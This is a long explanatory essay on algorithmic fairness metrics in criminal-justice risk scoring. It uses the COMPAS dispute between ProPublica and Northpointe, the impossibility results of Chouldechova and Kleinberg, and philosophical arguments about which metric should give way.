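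*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) lists several more metrics. *Equal accuracy* compares the share of predictions that are right, which is 70 percent in group A and 82 percent in group B. *Treatment equality* compares the ratio of missed people to wrongly flagged people, which is 1 to 1 in both groups. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a looser version of demographic parity, based on the "four-fifths rule" from American employment law. It requires only that the lower group's rate of favourable outcomes be at least 80 percent of the higher group's. Our tool fails even this test, because it leaves 50 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B unflagged, and 50 is only 71 percent of 70.

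Group metrics protect the average member of a group, as Carey and Wu point out, but don't guarantee fairness to individuals or to smaller groups within it. For example, a tool could have equal false positive rates for Black and white defendants and still wrongly flag young Black men far more often than anyone else, if it wrongly flagged few enough older Black men.

### Metrics for one person

*Individual fairness* requires that people who are alike in relevant respects get similar scores. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined it mathematically in 2012. Someone first has to define a distance d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand. The gap between their scores must not exceed that distance: |score(x) − score(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

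The 22-year-old shoplifter scored 5 on the Public Safety Assessment and would have scored 4 just after his twenty-third birthday. If a few days of age count as almost no distance, a one-point gap breaks the rule. Cut-offs cause the same problem for people just above and just below them. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning, explains that only a tool that decides partly at random can avoid this, by giving two nearly identical people nearly the same chance of a flag. Randomness is easier to accept in hiring, where an unlucky applicant can try another employer, than in bail.

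Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed *counterfactual fairness* in 2017. A tool meets this standard if a person would have been just as likely to be flagged had he belonged to another group: P(flagged if in A | x) = P(flagged if in B | x), where x is everything the tool's user knows about him. Because belonging to a group may have affected the rest of his file, an analyst can't test this just by changing the group named on it. The analyst needs a *structural causal model*, a set of equations describing how each fact about a person results from other facts and outside influences.

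Suppose a tool flags anyone with three or more earlier arrests, and a man from group A has exactly three. An analyst's model assumes that, because of heavier patrols, each member of group A has one more arrest than a member of group B would have for the same conduct. She uses the model to infer the man's conduct from his record, then calculates how many arrests he would have had in group B. He would have had two and would not have been flagged, so the tool fails the test. If her model had assumed that patrols make no difference, he would still have had three arrests and the tool would have passed. She cannot tell from arrest records alone which model is right.

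This partly answers Issa Kohler-Hausmann's objection to imagining that a person's race changes while the rest of his life stays the same, because here his arrests change too. But the analyst still has to decide what makes him the same person once his neighbourhood, school and record are all different.

### ProPublica against Northpointe

Most people who know about fairness metrics know about them because of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which described two arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped them when the owner's mother shouted. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. Borden's record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours,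 while Prater had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

Two cases are too few to judge a tool, so the journalists obtained the scores of people arrested in the county in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they matched these scores with court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missed hearings. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high", and ProPublica treated any score above "low" as a flag.

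| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Share flagged | 2,174 of 3,696 (59%) | 854 of 2,454 (35%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants not to have been flagged.

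Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, now called equivant, answered with a paper. Its separate statement, *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. The company argued that the scores predicted equally well for both races, and called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently.

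Both sides counted the same wrongly flagged people, 805 Black and 349 white. ProPublica divided them by everyone in each group who had no new arrest, which gives 45 and 23 percent. Northpointe wanted to divide them by everyone in each group who was flagged, which gives 37 and 41 percent, so by its measure the flags were wrong slightly more often for white defendants. The company said ProPublica's figures were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge can see that a defendant has been flagged but can't know whether police will rearrest him, so she has no use for a rate that applies only to people who won't be rearrested.

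ProPublica replied that it had looked at the tool from the defendants' side. The statistician Andrew Gelman told its reporters that a score could be unbiased for the person passing sentence and still be biased for the person receiving it. The same reply wrongly described the 45 percent as the share of Black defendants rated higher-risk whom the tool had misclassified, which is 37 percent.

Some of the other exchanges were about statistics rather than the meaning of fairness. Northpointe objected that counting "medium" scores as flags inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that counting only "high" scores widened the disparity, making Black defendants with no new arrest three times as likely to be flagged as their white counterparts.

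ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same sex and age group with similar records and the same later outcome. This is limited evidence that race raised the scores, because COMPAS also uses questionnaire answers about people's social circumstances and attitudes. The comparison left these out, and they may account for some or all of the gap. Using those answers might itself be unfair, but that is a separate objection.

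ProPublica was wrong to say that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to be rearrested than Black defendants with higher scores. Its own table shows that 59 percent of these white defendants were rearrested, compared with 63 percent of the Black defendants. A higher score did multiply the odds of rearrest by more for white defendants (2.2, compared with 1.6 for Black defendants), but their odds were lower to begin with.

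The data also contained an error. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the two-year rearrest rate in the main dataset was 45.1 percent when it should have been 36.2. ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years unless they had already been rearrested. Both predictive values in the table are therefore too high. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive rates, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

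Anthony Flores and colleagues argued that the right test was calibration, which they found COMPAS passed. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates followed directly from using a tool without predictive bias on groups with different base rates. She also showed that the gap could do harm. If a court gives stricter penalties to everyone with a high score, people who would not have reoffended will receive those penalties more often in one group than in the other.

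For Northpointe, fairness meant that defendants flagged as high risk should be equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. ProPublica thought that people who would not reoffend should be equally likely to be flagged, whatever their race. Some critics also had a non-comparative complaint. The law professor Danielle Citron objected to relying on a tool that was wrong 40 percent of the time, which would be a problem even if the mistakes were spread evenly across races.

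People are shocked that Borden scored higher than Prater despite having a much less serious record, and no group metric tests for that. Age probably explains much of the difference, since ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to score above "low". Whether the scores were unfair then depends on whether an 18-year-old and a 41-year-old count as alike. Individual fairness leaves that question to whoever defines the distance between people.

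COMPAS is still in use. California's prisons have used it for at least a decade to score prisoners' risk of reoffending, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI*, and in June 2026 the state listed it among six high-risk automated systems. A year earlier, the corrections department had said it used none (CalMatters, 2025). *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) describes a New Mexico jail where staff use COMPAS to decide how securely to house people. The Broward figures are a poor guide to either place, because they come from people awaiting trial more than ten years ago, and the New Mexico jail uses the tool to predict misconduct inside the jail, not new arrests.

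### Testing the matches

Many writers have tried to say which idea of justice each metric expresses. *Relative notions of fairness* links metrics to three views of equal opportunity. The chapter links calibration to the narrow view, on which people who are similarly qualified today should have similar chances. It links equal error rates to the middle view, on which decision-makers should discount differences that past injustice has caused. It tentatively links demographic parity to the broad view, which comes from Rawls and holds that society should give people of equal ability and ambition equal prospects throughout their lives.

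Kuppler and colleagues instead link demographic parity to luck egalitarianism, and report that others have linked it to plain egalitarianism. This disagreement suggests that the links are loose. The table gives the match that seems closest for each metric.

| Metric | Closest idea of justice |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Luck egalitarianism, if the difference between the groups is a matter of luck |
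| Equal false positive rates, equalized odds | Equality of opportunity: the same outcome should bring the same chance of a flag |
| Equal predictive value, calibration | Formal justice: the same label should mean the same for everyone |
| Individual fairness | Formal justice, or whichever theory supplies the measure of likeness |
| Counterfactual fairness | Luck egalitarianism, applied one person at a time |

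**Demographic parity.** Suppose the 20-point gap between groups A and B is entirely due to bad luck, and the county closes it by flagging 40 percent of each. If a flag means jail, a luck egalitarian may welcome the 100 fewer flags in group A, though 100 more people in group B now face jail to make the rates equal. If a flag instead means a place in drug treatment, the same change takes 100 places from group A, the unlucky group, which needs them more. Kuppler and colleagues conclude that the metric makes sense only where people should get less if they are responsible for their situation. When the aim is to help people in need, it doesn't matter whether they are to blame.

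**Equal error rates.** Kuppler and colleagues also doubt that equality of opportunity applies to mistakes, because it is a principle for handing out jobs and other positions, where better-qualified people have a better claim. People may deserve or need different amounts of a resource, but nobody qualifies for a smaller chance of being misjudged. A tool can satisfy equalized odds and still be wrong more often about people who will be rearrested than about people who won't, as long as each of these error rates is the same in every group. Kuppler and colleagues would prefer everyone to face the same chance of error, and think equal accuracy and treatment equality come closer to this.

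The worked example passes treatment equality but fails equal accuracy. Equal accuracy also gives the same weight to jailing a harmless man as to releasing a dangerous one. *Relative notions of fairness* argues that wrongful denial of freedom matters more, and that uneven false positive rates matter because they show which communities bear the burden of the system's mistakes. It adds that the harm from releasing people who reoffend depends on how many there are, not on which group they belong to. This last claim is doubtful if offenders mostly harm people in their own neighbourhoods, because then wrongful releases also burden some communities more than others.

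A rate also doesn't show how many people bear a burden. Suppose police begin arresting twice as many people from group A, and the new defendants resemble the old ones. The tool now scores 2,000 people from group A and wrongly flags 300 of them instead of 150. Its false positive rate is still 30 percent, and the other group metrics don't change either. The same problem arises in the textbook chapter's example of a bank that discourages some people from applying for loans, because the bank's rates describe only those who apply.

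**Calibration** guarantees that scores are right on average, but not that they distinguish well between individuals. Suppose 50 percent of people in group A and 30 percent in group B are rearrested. A tool that gave everyone their group's rate as a score would be perfectly calibrated. Yet two people with identical records would get different scores because of their group, which is the opposite of treating like cases alike. Calibration is still useful to a utilitarian, who needs to know how likely a rearrest is before weighing the harm of jail against the harm of release.

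**Individual fairness** requires treating similar people similarly, so nearly all its moral content is in the distance, the measure of how similar two people are. A county could base the distance on the criminal record alone, in which case the metric expresses formal justice and little else. It could also count three arrests in a heavily patrolled district the same as two elsewhere, much as a university might treat a test score of 1200 from a poor school like 1400 from a good one. That adjustment moves the metric close to luck egalitarianism.

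**Counterfactual fairness** removes the effects of bad luck from a man's risk score if they come from his group. Police may have arrested him for things they ignore elsewhere, so that the score overstates his risk and correcting it makes the forecast more accurate. Or poor schools and housing may have made him more likely to commit a robbery. In that case, the court would treat him as if he had not had those disadvantages, though he would still pose the higher risk to the people he might rob. *Relative notions of fairness* raises a similar worry about lending, where taking the middle view to its limit could mean giving someone a large loan that he cannot repay.

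### Predicting and allocating

Kuppler and colleagues think much of this trouble comes from treating two separate tasks as one. In the *prediction task*, an agency estimates something it doesn't yet know about a person. In the *decision task*, it adopts a rule for allocating a benefit or burden, such as "give this amount to anyone who has this attribute". They argue that most of the moral judgments, including the choice of what to predict, belong in the rule.

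Kuppler and colleagues give the example of an employment office that forecasts who will still be out of work in six months and uses the forecast to allocate training places. If employers discriminate against women, an accurate forecast will show that women are more likely to stay unemployed. Making the forecast equal for men and women would hide this, and women would lose places they need. Kuppler and colleagues would keep the forecast accurate and have the office write a rule that gives more help to people with worse prospects.

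A court could respond to a forecast that a defendant will miss his hearing by jailing him for a night or by giving him a lift to the courthouse. These responses would not be equally just, even though the forecast's error rates would be the same.

Kuppler and colleagues compared the metrics with theories of distribution and found no metric for strict egalitarianism, desert, sufficiency or priority. Suppose a county has 50 places in supported housing for people awaiting trial. A strict egalitarian would use them to make everyone's overall resources as equal as possible, and someone who believes in desert would give them to people who had earned them, perhaps by keeping every appointment. On the *sufficiency* view, everyone should have enough, so the places should go to people without a bed. On the *priority* view, a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, so the county should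 start with whoever is worst off. The tables above can't show whether the county followed any of these principles, because they record groups, flags and arrests but not what people have, need or have earned.

Rawls's difference principle is also hard to express as a fairness metric. In 2020 Natalia Martinez and colleagues borrowed its concern for the worst-off when they proposed reducing the error rate of whichever group has the highest one. In the worked example, a developer would work on group A, where 30 percent of predictions are wrong, before group B, where 18 percent are. But the group with the highest error rate may not be the one whose members are worst off in life.

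Separating the tasks also helps to sort complaints about data. Kuppler and colleagues distinguish *statistical bias*, where the data misdescribe the world, from *societal bias*, where the data accurately describe an unjust world. If patrols inflate group A's arrest records, the developer should fix the prediction. If deprivation has led to more offending, the prediction should stay accurate and the county should respond to it differently, for instance with housing or treatment. Nobody can tell from arrest records how much of the 20-point gap comes from each kind of bias.

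Courts seldom separate the two tasks as fully as this advice requires. Northpointe's software turned its scores into "low", "medium" and "high", so a judge in Broward County received a forecast that already included part of the decision. Kuppler and colleagues also rely on a "(hopefully) benevolent decision-maker" to use the accurate forecast well. If a county jails everyone who is flagged, an accurate forecast just passes on the earlier injustice.

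### Claims that no rate records

Kuppler and colleagues set aside retributive and procedural justice as less relevant to the automated decisions that computer scientists usually discuss, but both are hard to leave out in a criminal court.

Retributive justice depends on what a person has done, which the tables don't record. A result that every metric counts as a success can still be unjust in this sense. For example, police rearrested 350 of the flagged people in group A, but if a court had given those people longer sentences because of the forecast, they would have served the extra time for something they had not yet done. A later section discusses this objection.

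Group fairness metrics compare rates, which don't identify individuals, so they can't show who has a claim to corrective justice. If a tool wrongly flags one man in a group instead of another, every group metric stays the same, even though a different man now has the claim to redress.

The metrics capture a little of procedural justice. Individual fairness measures consistency and the error rates measure accuracy, two of Gerald Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure. But equal outcomes can conceal unequal treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how a model can favour a group through one input and penalize it through another, so that the effects cancel out in the final rates. Ferrara proposes comparing the reasons for the model's results as well as the results themselves.

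The metrics also do not measure whether a defendant saw his score, understood it or had a chance to correct it. In a county that scores thousands of people a year, none of the rates would visibly change if the shoplifter could have another man's missed hearing removed from his file.

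## Why can the metrics not all be met, and which should give way?

ProPublica and Northpointe were each right about the rate they had chosen. Northpointe could not have equalized COMPAS's false positive rates without changing some other rate, because a single equation connects the rates.

### The equation behind the dispute

The equation comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Alexandra Chouldechova's paper on COMPAS, and anyone can derive it from a table of flags and new arrests. Call the base rate p and the positive predictive value PPV, and let FPR and FNR stand for the false positive and false negative rates. For a group of N people:

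1. Police rearrest pN people. The tool flagged all of these except the share it missed, which makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. PPV is the share of flags that are correct, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. That makes pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags.
3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest. N cancels out.

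**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

In the example from the previous section, police rearrested 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 300 of the 1,000 in group B. In both groups, police rearrested 70 percent of the people the tool flagged, and the tool failed to flag 30 percent of those rearrested. The last two terms of the equation are therefore the same for A and B. The first term is the odds of a new arrest, which are 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B. So the false positive rate is 30 percent in group A and about 13 percent in group B. No adjustment to the tool can make the false positive rates equal while the other two rates stay equal across the groups.

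The county has to let one of the three measures differ between the groups, and at present it lets the false positive rate differ. If it instead raised group B's false positive rate to 30 percent and still missed the same share of people who have a new arrest, it would wrongly flag 210 of the 700 people in group B with no new arrest. With the 210 it flags correctly, that would make 420 flags instead of 300. A flagged person would then have a 50 percent chance of a new arrest in group B and a 70 percent chance in group A. The change would not benefit the 120 additional people flagged or anyone in group A.

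The county could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 13 percent and keep flags 70 percent reliable. By the equation, the tool would then have to miss 70 percent of the people in group A whom police rearrest, instead of 30 percent. Similarly, Chouldechova found that COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who were rearrested, instead of 28 percent, to match the false positive rate for white defendants with equally reliable flags.

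She thought that letting predictive values differ might be the best choice, at least in some cases, because even a small difference allows a wide range of error rates. One way to do this is to set a different cut-off for each race, which would very probably be unlawful in the United States.

Differences in age, sex, criminal record and current charge explain only part of the racial gap in COMPAS's errors. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for those four factors, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

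### The same problem with scores

A county might hope to avoid the problem by giving judges a probability instead of a flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't work. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70 percent have a new arrest, and likewise for every other score.
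- *Balance for the negative class*: people with no new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions apply the idea of equal error rates to scores. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group must equal its base rate, p. Let y be the average score of people with a new arrest and x the average score of people without one. Then p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If y is 0.7 in both groups, x must be 0.3 in group A, where p is 0.5, and about 0.13 in group B, where p is 0.3. When base rates differ, x and y can both be the same in the two groups only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the tool never makes a mistake.

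Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can approximately satisfy all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. They assumed nothing about how the scores are produced, so the result applies to a judge who estimates risks in her head as well as to a computer. They deliberately did not recommend which condition should give way.

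This theorem rules out an exception that Chouldechova's equation allows. If a tool flagged only people who would be rearrested, PPV would be 1 and the false positive rate would be zero in every group, even if the tool missed many people. But people it had not flagged would be rearrested more often in the group with the higher base rate, so not being flagged would indicate a different risk in each group.

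### Coins and defendants

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that, of the usual metrics, fairness requires only calibration within groups. In his example, people in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A forecaster reads the labels and predicts heads for every coin whose chance of heads is above one half.

Suppose room 1 has 12 coins with a 75 percent chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5 percent chance. Room 2 has 10 coins with a 60 percent chance and 10 with a 40 percent chance. We should expect 10 heads and 10 tails in each room, so the base rates are equal.

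| Expected results | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The forecaster had the best possible evidence about every coin and used it the same way in both rooms, so the predictions seem fair. But the false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values all differ between the rooms, only because room 1 has more coins with extreme chances. Hedden concluded that none of these rates has to be equal for a prediction to be fair. Calibration does hold, because coins labelled 60 percent land heads 60 percent of the time in both rooms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks breaking calibration would be unfair because the same score would then be different evidence about people in different groups.

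The example shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness, but it may not show that they never matter. In *People are not coins* (2022), Eleonora Viganò and colleagues replied that the label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score describes how other people who resemble him have behaved. A developer chose which similarities to count. If the developer had included employment as well as age and criminal record, the same man might have scored 40 percent instead of 60, and both scores could be calibrated.

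Lily Hu made a related objection in 2025, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. An imperfect tool can be calibrated for Black and white people or for men and women, but not for every group a person belongs to. COMPAS does well on the usual test, which compares races. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues found that among defendants with a score of 7, 60 percent of those who were white and 61 percent of those who were Black were rearrested. But if the figure were 75 percent for people under 25 and 45 percent for everyone else, a 50-year-old could reasonably say that a 7 did not mean the same thing for him. Hu's objection weakens the claim that a calibrated score means the same for everybody, but it doesn't make calibration worthless.

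A dishonest official could also satisfy calibration. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine one who wants to release every white defendant. 20 percent of each race will reoffend, and the official detains anyone whose risk score is above 30 percent. He uses Black defendants' records to give them scores of 10, 20 or 40 percent, and detains those who score 40. He ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, but he never detains a white defendant. Hedden can accept this, because he claimed only that calibration is necessary for fairness. But a county can't establish that its tool is fair just by showing that the scores are calibrated.

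### What to believe and what to do

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that predictive value and error rates are relevant to different questions. Predictive value is relevant to what a judge should believe about a defendant who has been flagged. But a court also has to decide what to do with him, and that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Hellman thinks fairness is mainly about how we treat people, so she considers error rates more relevant to it.

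Hellman's argument concerns the balance between false positives and false negatives. Criminal trials require proof beyond reasonable doubt because we would rather acquit several guilty people than convict an innocent one. If a court accepted more wrongful convictions of one group to avoid wrongful acquittals, we would suspect that it cared less about that group. Similarly, Hellman thinks that a tool with a different balance of errors for two groups is probably treating one of them unfairly, although the difference alone doesn't prove it. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King make a similar argument about whether decision-makers care equally about each group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as *prima facie* evidence of unfairness.

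In ProPublica's figures, COMPAS wrongly flagged about three Black defendants for every two it missed, and about three white defendants for every four it missed. So COMPAS also does badly on treatment equality, the metric that compares this ratio across groups. But the invented tool for groups A and B passes treatment equality despite its unequal false positive rates. People who agree that errors matter more than predictive value may therefore still disagree about whether that tool is fair.

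The coin example is also a problem for this test. In room 1 the forecaster wrongly predicts heads three times as often as he wrongly predicts tails, and in room 2 the two errors are equally common, but he doesn't care less about the people in room 1. A county that finds a lopsided ratio of errors should look for the cause before concluding that anyone was treated with less concern.

Belief and action are also hard to keep apart in a courtroom. If a flag means a 70 percent risk in one group and 50 percent in the other, a judge who knows this has a reason to take the flag more seriously for the first group. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that uncalibrated scores give decision-makers an incentive to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. If a county changed its tool to equalize error rates, judges could therefore undo the change by taking race into account themselves.

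This is a good reason to give judges calibrated scores, but it doesn't settle how they should respond to a high one. Airport security, for example, deliberately ignores differences in risk by scanning everyone's bag. Many people would think it less fair to search only the passengers with the highest risk scores, even if the scores were accurate.

### When the risk comes from an injustice

The arguments so far would apply to any two groups with different base rates. Many people think it matters *why* the rates differ.

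Hellman argues that we have a duty not to *compound* an injustice. Her example is an insurer that charges a woman more because her partner beats her. The insurer didn't cause the abuse, and it may be right that she is more likely to be injured. But it uses the effect of a wrong someone did to her as a reason to make her worse off. A court might do something similar if it jailed a man because of a high risk that resulted from childhood abuse, or from a city's decision to leave his neighbourhood without decent schools. This objection applies even if the risk score is accurate.

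Hellman treats this duty as one reason to be weighed against others. A judge also has to consider the people the man might harm, who may be victims of the same neglected schools and housing. The duty also applies to individuals, whereas equalizing error rates helps or harms members of a group whether or not their own risk comes from an injustice. The duty could justify a lower score for a white man who was abused as a child and no change for a Black man from a wealthy family.

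Seth Lazar and Jake Stone (2023) were more concerned with how well a tool works for disadvantaged groups. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and developers could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for the advantaged group. On this view, using such a model reinforces the earlier injustice.

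In the two-group example, the tool misclassifies 30 percent of group A and 18 percent of group B. Suppose A is the disadvantaged group, and a developer finds a version that misclassifies 25 percent of A and 19 percent of B. On Lazar and Stone's view, the new version would be better. The developer would not have to make the tool worse for group B just to equalise the error rates, as she might if equal accuracy were required. Their condition also allows for some groups being harder to predict. Outcomes are more uncertain in a group where half will be rearrested than in one where almost nobody will be.

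But "unreasonably" leaves a lot to judgment, and a disadvantaged group doesn't always benefit from better predictions. If police arrest people in group A for things they ignore elsewhere, a tool that predicts those arrests more accurately could send more people from group A to jail.

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Zhang objects to making accuracy the goal at all. Zhang starts from Elizabeth Anderson's relational equality, which holds that people are entitled to whatever they need to take part in society as equals. In an unjust society, the same decision can harm one group more than another. After a week in jail, one man may lose his job and his flat, while another has savings and an employer who will wait. A tool that was equally accurate about both men's groups could still push one group further from equal standing, so equal accuracy isn't sufficient for relational equality. It isn't necessary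 either, because a less accurate tool that kept more disadvantaged people out of jail might bring the groups closer to equal standing.

Zhang concludes that bail tools should lower the risk scores of Black defendants if relational equality is the right theory and a county is going to use a tool. Zhang leaves open the possibility that abolishing pretrial detention would be fairer still.

Even someone who accepts both assumptions could dispute the conclusion. People also need safety from violence to live as equals, and a tool that releases more dangerous people from a disadvantaged neighbourhood may make their neighbours less safe. Race is also a rough guide to how much damage jail will do. If the worry is that a defendant will lose his job and home, the court could ask him about them. That would also help poor white defendants and avoid the legal problem of scoring people by race.

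### Looking beyond the single decision

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, thinks the conflict between metrics seems so hard to resolve because people look at one decision in isolation. He thinks two things outside that decision make the conflict serious. Past and present discrimination has left Black Americans with a higher average risk, and courts respond to high risk with jail.

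If the county replaced its tool with a perfect one, it would flag exactly the 500 people in group A and 300 in group B whom police would later rearrest. With no errors, the tool would pass both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's. But if the county jailed everyone flagged, it would still jail 200 more people from group A than from group B. Green argues that if group A's higher risk results from oppression, the court is in effect punishing a community for what others have done to it, and the perfect metrics make this look fair.

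Green proposes two kinds of reform. The *relational response* is to reduce the difference in risk before anyone reaches court. A state could repeal offences that were created to control minorities, or expand access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which research has linked to lower crime. The *structural response* is to make a high score less harmful. Courts could detain fewer people and offer support to those at high risk. He cites places that stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without an increase in reoffending.

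Green would choose among such reforms before asking whether an algorithm could help. Several states already use software to clear old criminal records faster. Green thinks some reforms won't need an algorithm and that some algorithms will do more harm than good.

The structural response can make the choice of metric much less contentious. If flagged defendants are given a lift to the courthouse, those wrongly flagged lose very little, and few people will mind that this happens to 30 percent of one group and 13 percent of another. But the equation still holds, and it becomes important again whenever the response to a flag is scarce or unpleasant. If the county can afford 400 places in a treatment programme and the tool flags 800 people, someone has to decide who gets them. If the county still jails a few people whom it considers very dangerous, it has to decide what error rates to accept for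 them.

A relational response such as better schools might narrow the gap in risk over twenty years, but a judge has to decide about a defendant today. Green could say that the judge should release the defendant and that the county should stop asking her to predict risk, but that is an argument against preventive detention and would apply even if every group had the same base rate.

Green accepts that his approach is not a precise plan and can't end disagreement about values. Its first step is to decide whether a disparity reflects an unjust social hierarchy, and he expects people to give different answers. He wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say in this because he thinks they are generally better at recognising such hierarchies. Someone who agrees with Robert Nozick that justice depends on how people acquired what they have would probably reject the question.

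### Does fairness cost public safety?

A county that equalizes detention rates or false positive rates may have to release some people who are more dangerous than others it detains. Corbett-Davies and colleagues tried to measure this effect in 2017, using ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County.

They began with a rule that detains everyone whose risk of violent crime is above a single cut-off. If the risk estimates are right, no other rule that detains the same number of people prevents more violence. The single cut-off also holds every defendant to the same standard, which they describe as one important understanding of equality. Rules that equalize detention rates or false positive rates generally require a different cut-off for each race.

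To estimate the difference, they trained their own model to predict an arrest for a violent offence within two years, using all the available information except race. Each rule detained 30 percent of defendants, the same share that COMPAS had scored as medium or high risk. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, each time building the rules on 70 percent of the defendants and testing them on the rest.

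| Rule | Detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Detain the same share of each race | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detain the same share of each race among people with a similar number of convictions | 10% | 4% |

The increases are relative to violent crime by released defendants under the single cut-off, so the number of extra victims depends on how common that crime was. However, the single cut-off detained a larger share of Black defendants (40 percent) than of white defendants (18 percent). Among those with no new arrest for violence, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

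Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that the supposed cost comes largely from bad data. They compared Black people in the COMPAS data with otherwise similar people of other races, and estimated that Black people's risk scores were 12 to 19 percent higher. They then trained an ordinary statistical model on the data and found that it increased the racial disparity by about a fifth.

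Next, they searched for a version of the model that satisfied demographic parity. They tested the standard model and the parity model on 1,244 people, using corrected records of who had been rearrested within two years. The paper counts "low risk" as the positive result, so its "false positives" are people rated low risk who were rearrested. In this table, as elsewhere, a flag means "high risk".

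| | Flagged | Flagged, no new arrest | Not flagged, new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 621 Black people, standard model | 218 | 63 | 107 |
| 621 Black people, parity model | 14 | 2 | 250 |
| 623 others, standard model | 82 | 27 | 124 |
| 623 others, parity model | 9 | 1 | 171 |

The parity model almost eliminated wrongful flags because it labelled only about 2 percent of people as high risk, compared with 24 percent under the standard model. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detainees fixed and examined the effect of changing which defendants a county detains, whereas Cofone and Khern-am-nuai let the number fall. A county could get a similar result without any fairness metric by raising its cut-off until it detained almost nobody. Detaining so few people may be a good idea, but the result doesn't show that parity would have no downside in a county that kept detaining 30 percent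 of defendants.

Their results for equalized odds are more encouraging. This version of the model flagged 219 people instead of 431. Its accuracy, measured against new arrests, barely fell, from 75 to 74 percent for Black people and from 78–79 to 78 percent for others. It wrongly flagged 102 fewer people but missed 110 more who were rearrested, and whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake is worse. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* cites estimates that officials consider missing a reoffender between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. People who think it is worse to jail a harmless person would prefer the new version. Its error rates, measured against arrests, were also still unequal. It missed 51 percent of the Black people who were rearrested and 72 percent of the others who were.

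### How biased would the arrests have to be?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue mainly that a tool can become worse at predicting *arrests* without becoming worse at predicting *crime*, and this argument doesn't depend on these counts. If police arrest Black people too readily, a fairness constraint may cancel out the bias. They accept that it could also correct too much, but they say it doesn't harm society if it corrects by no more than the bias in the arrest data.

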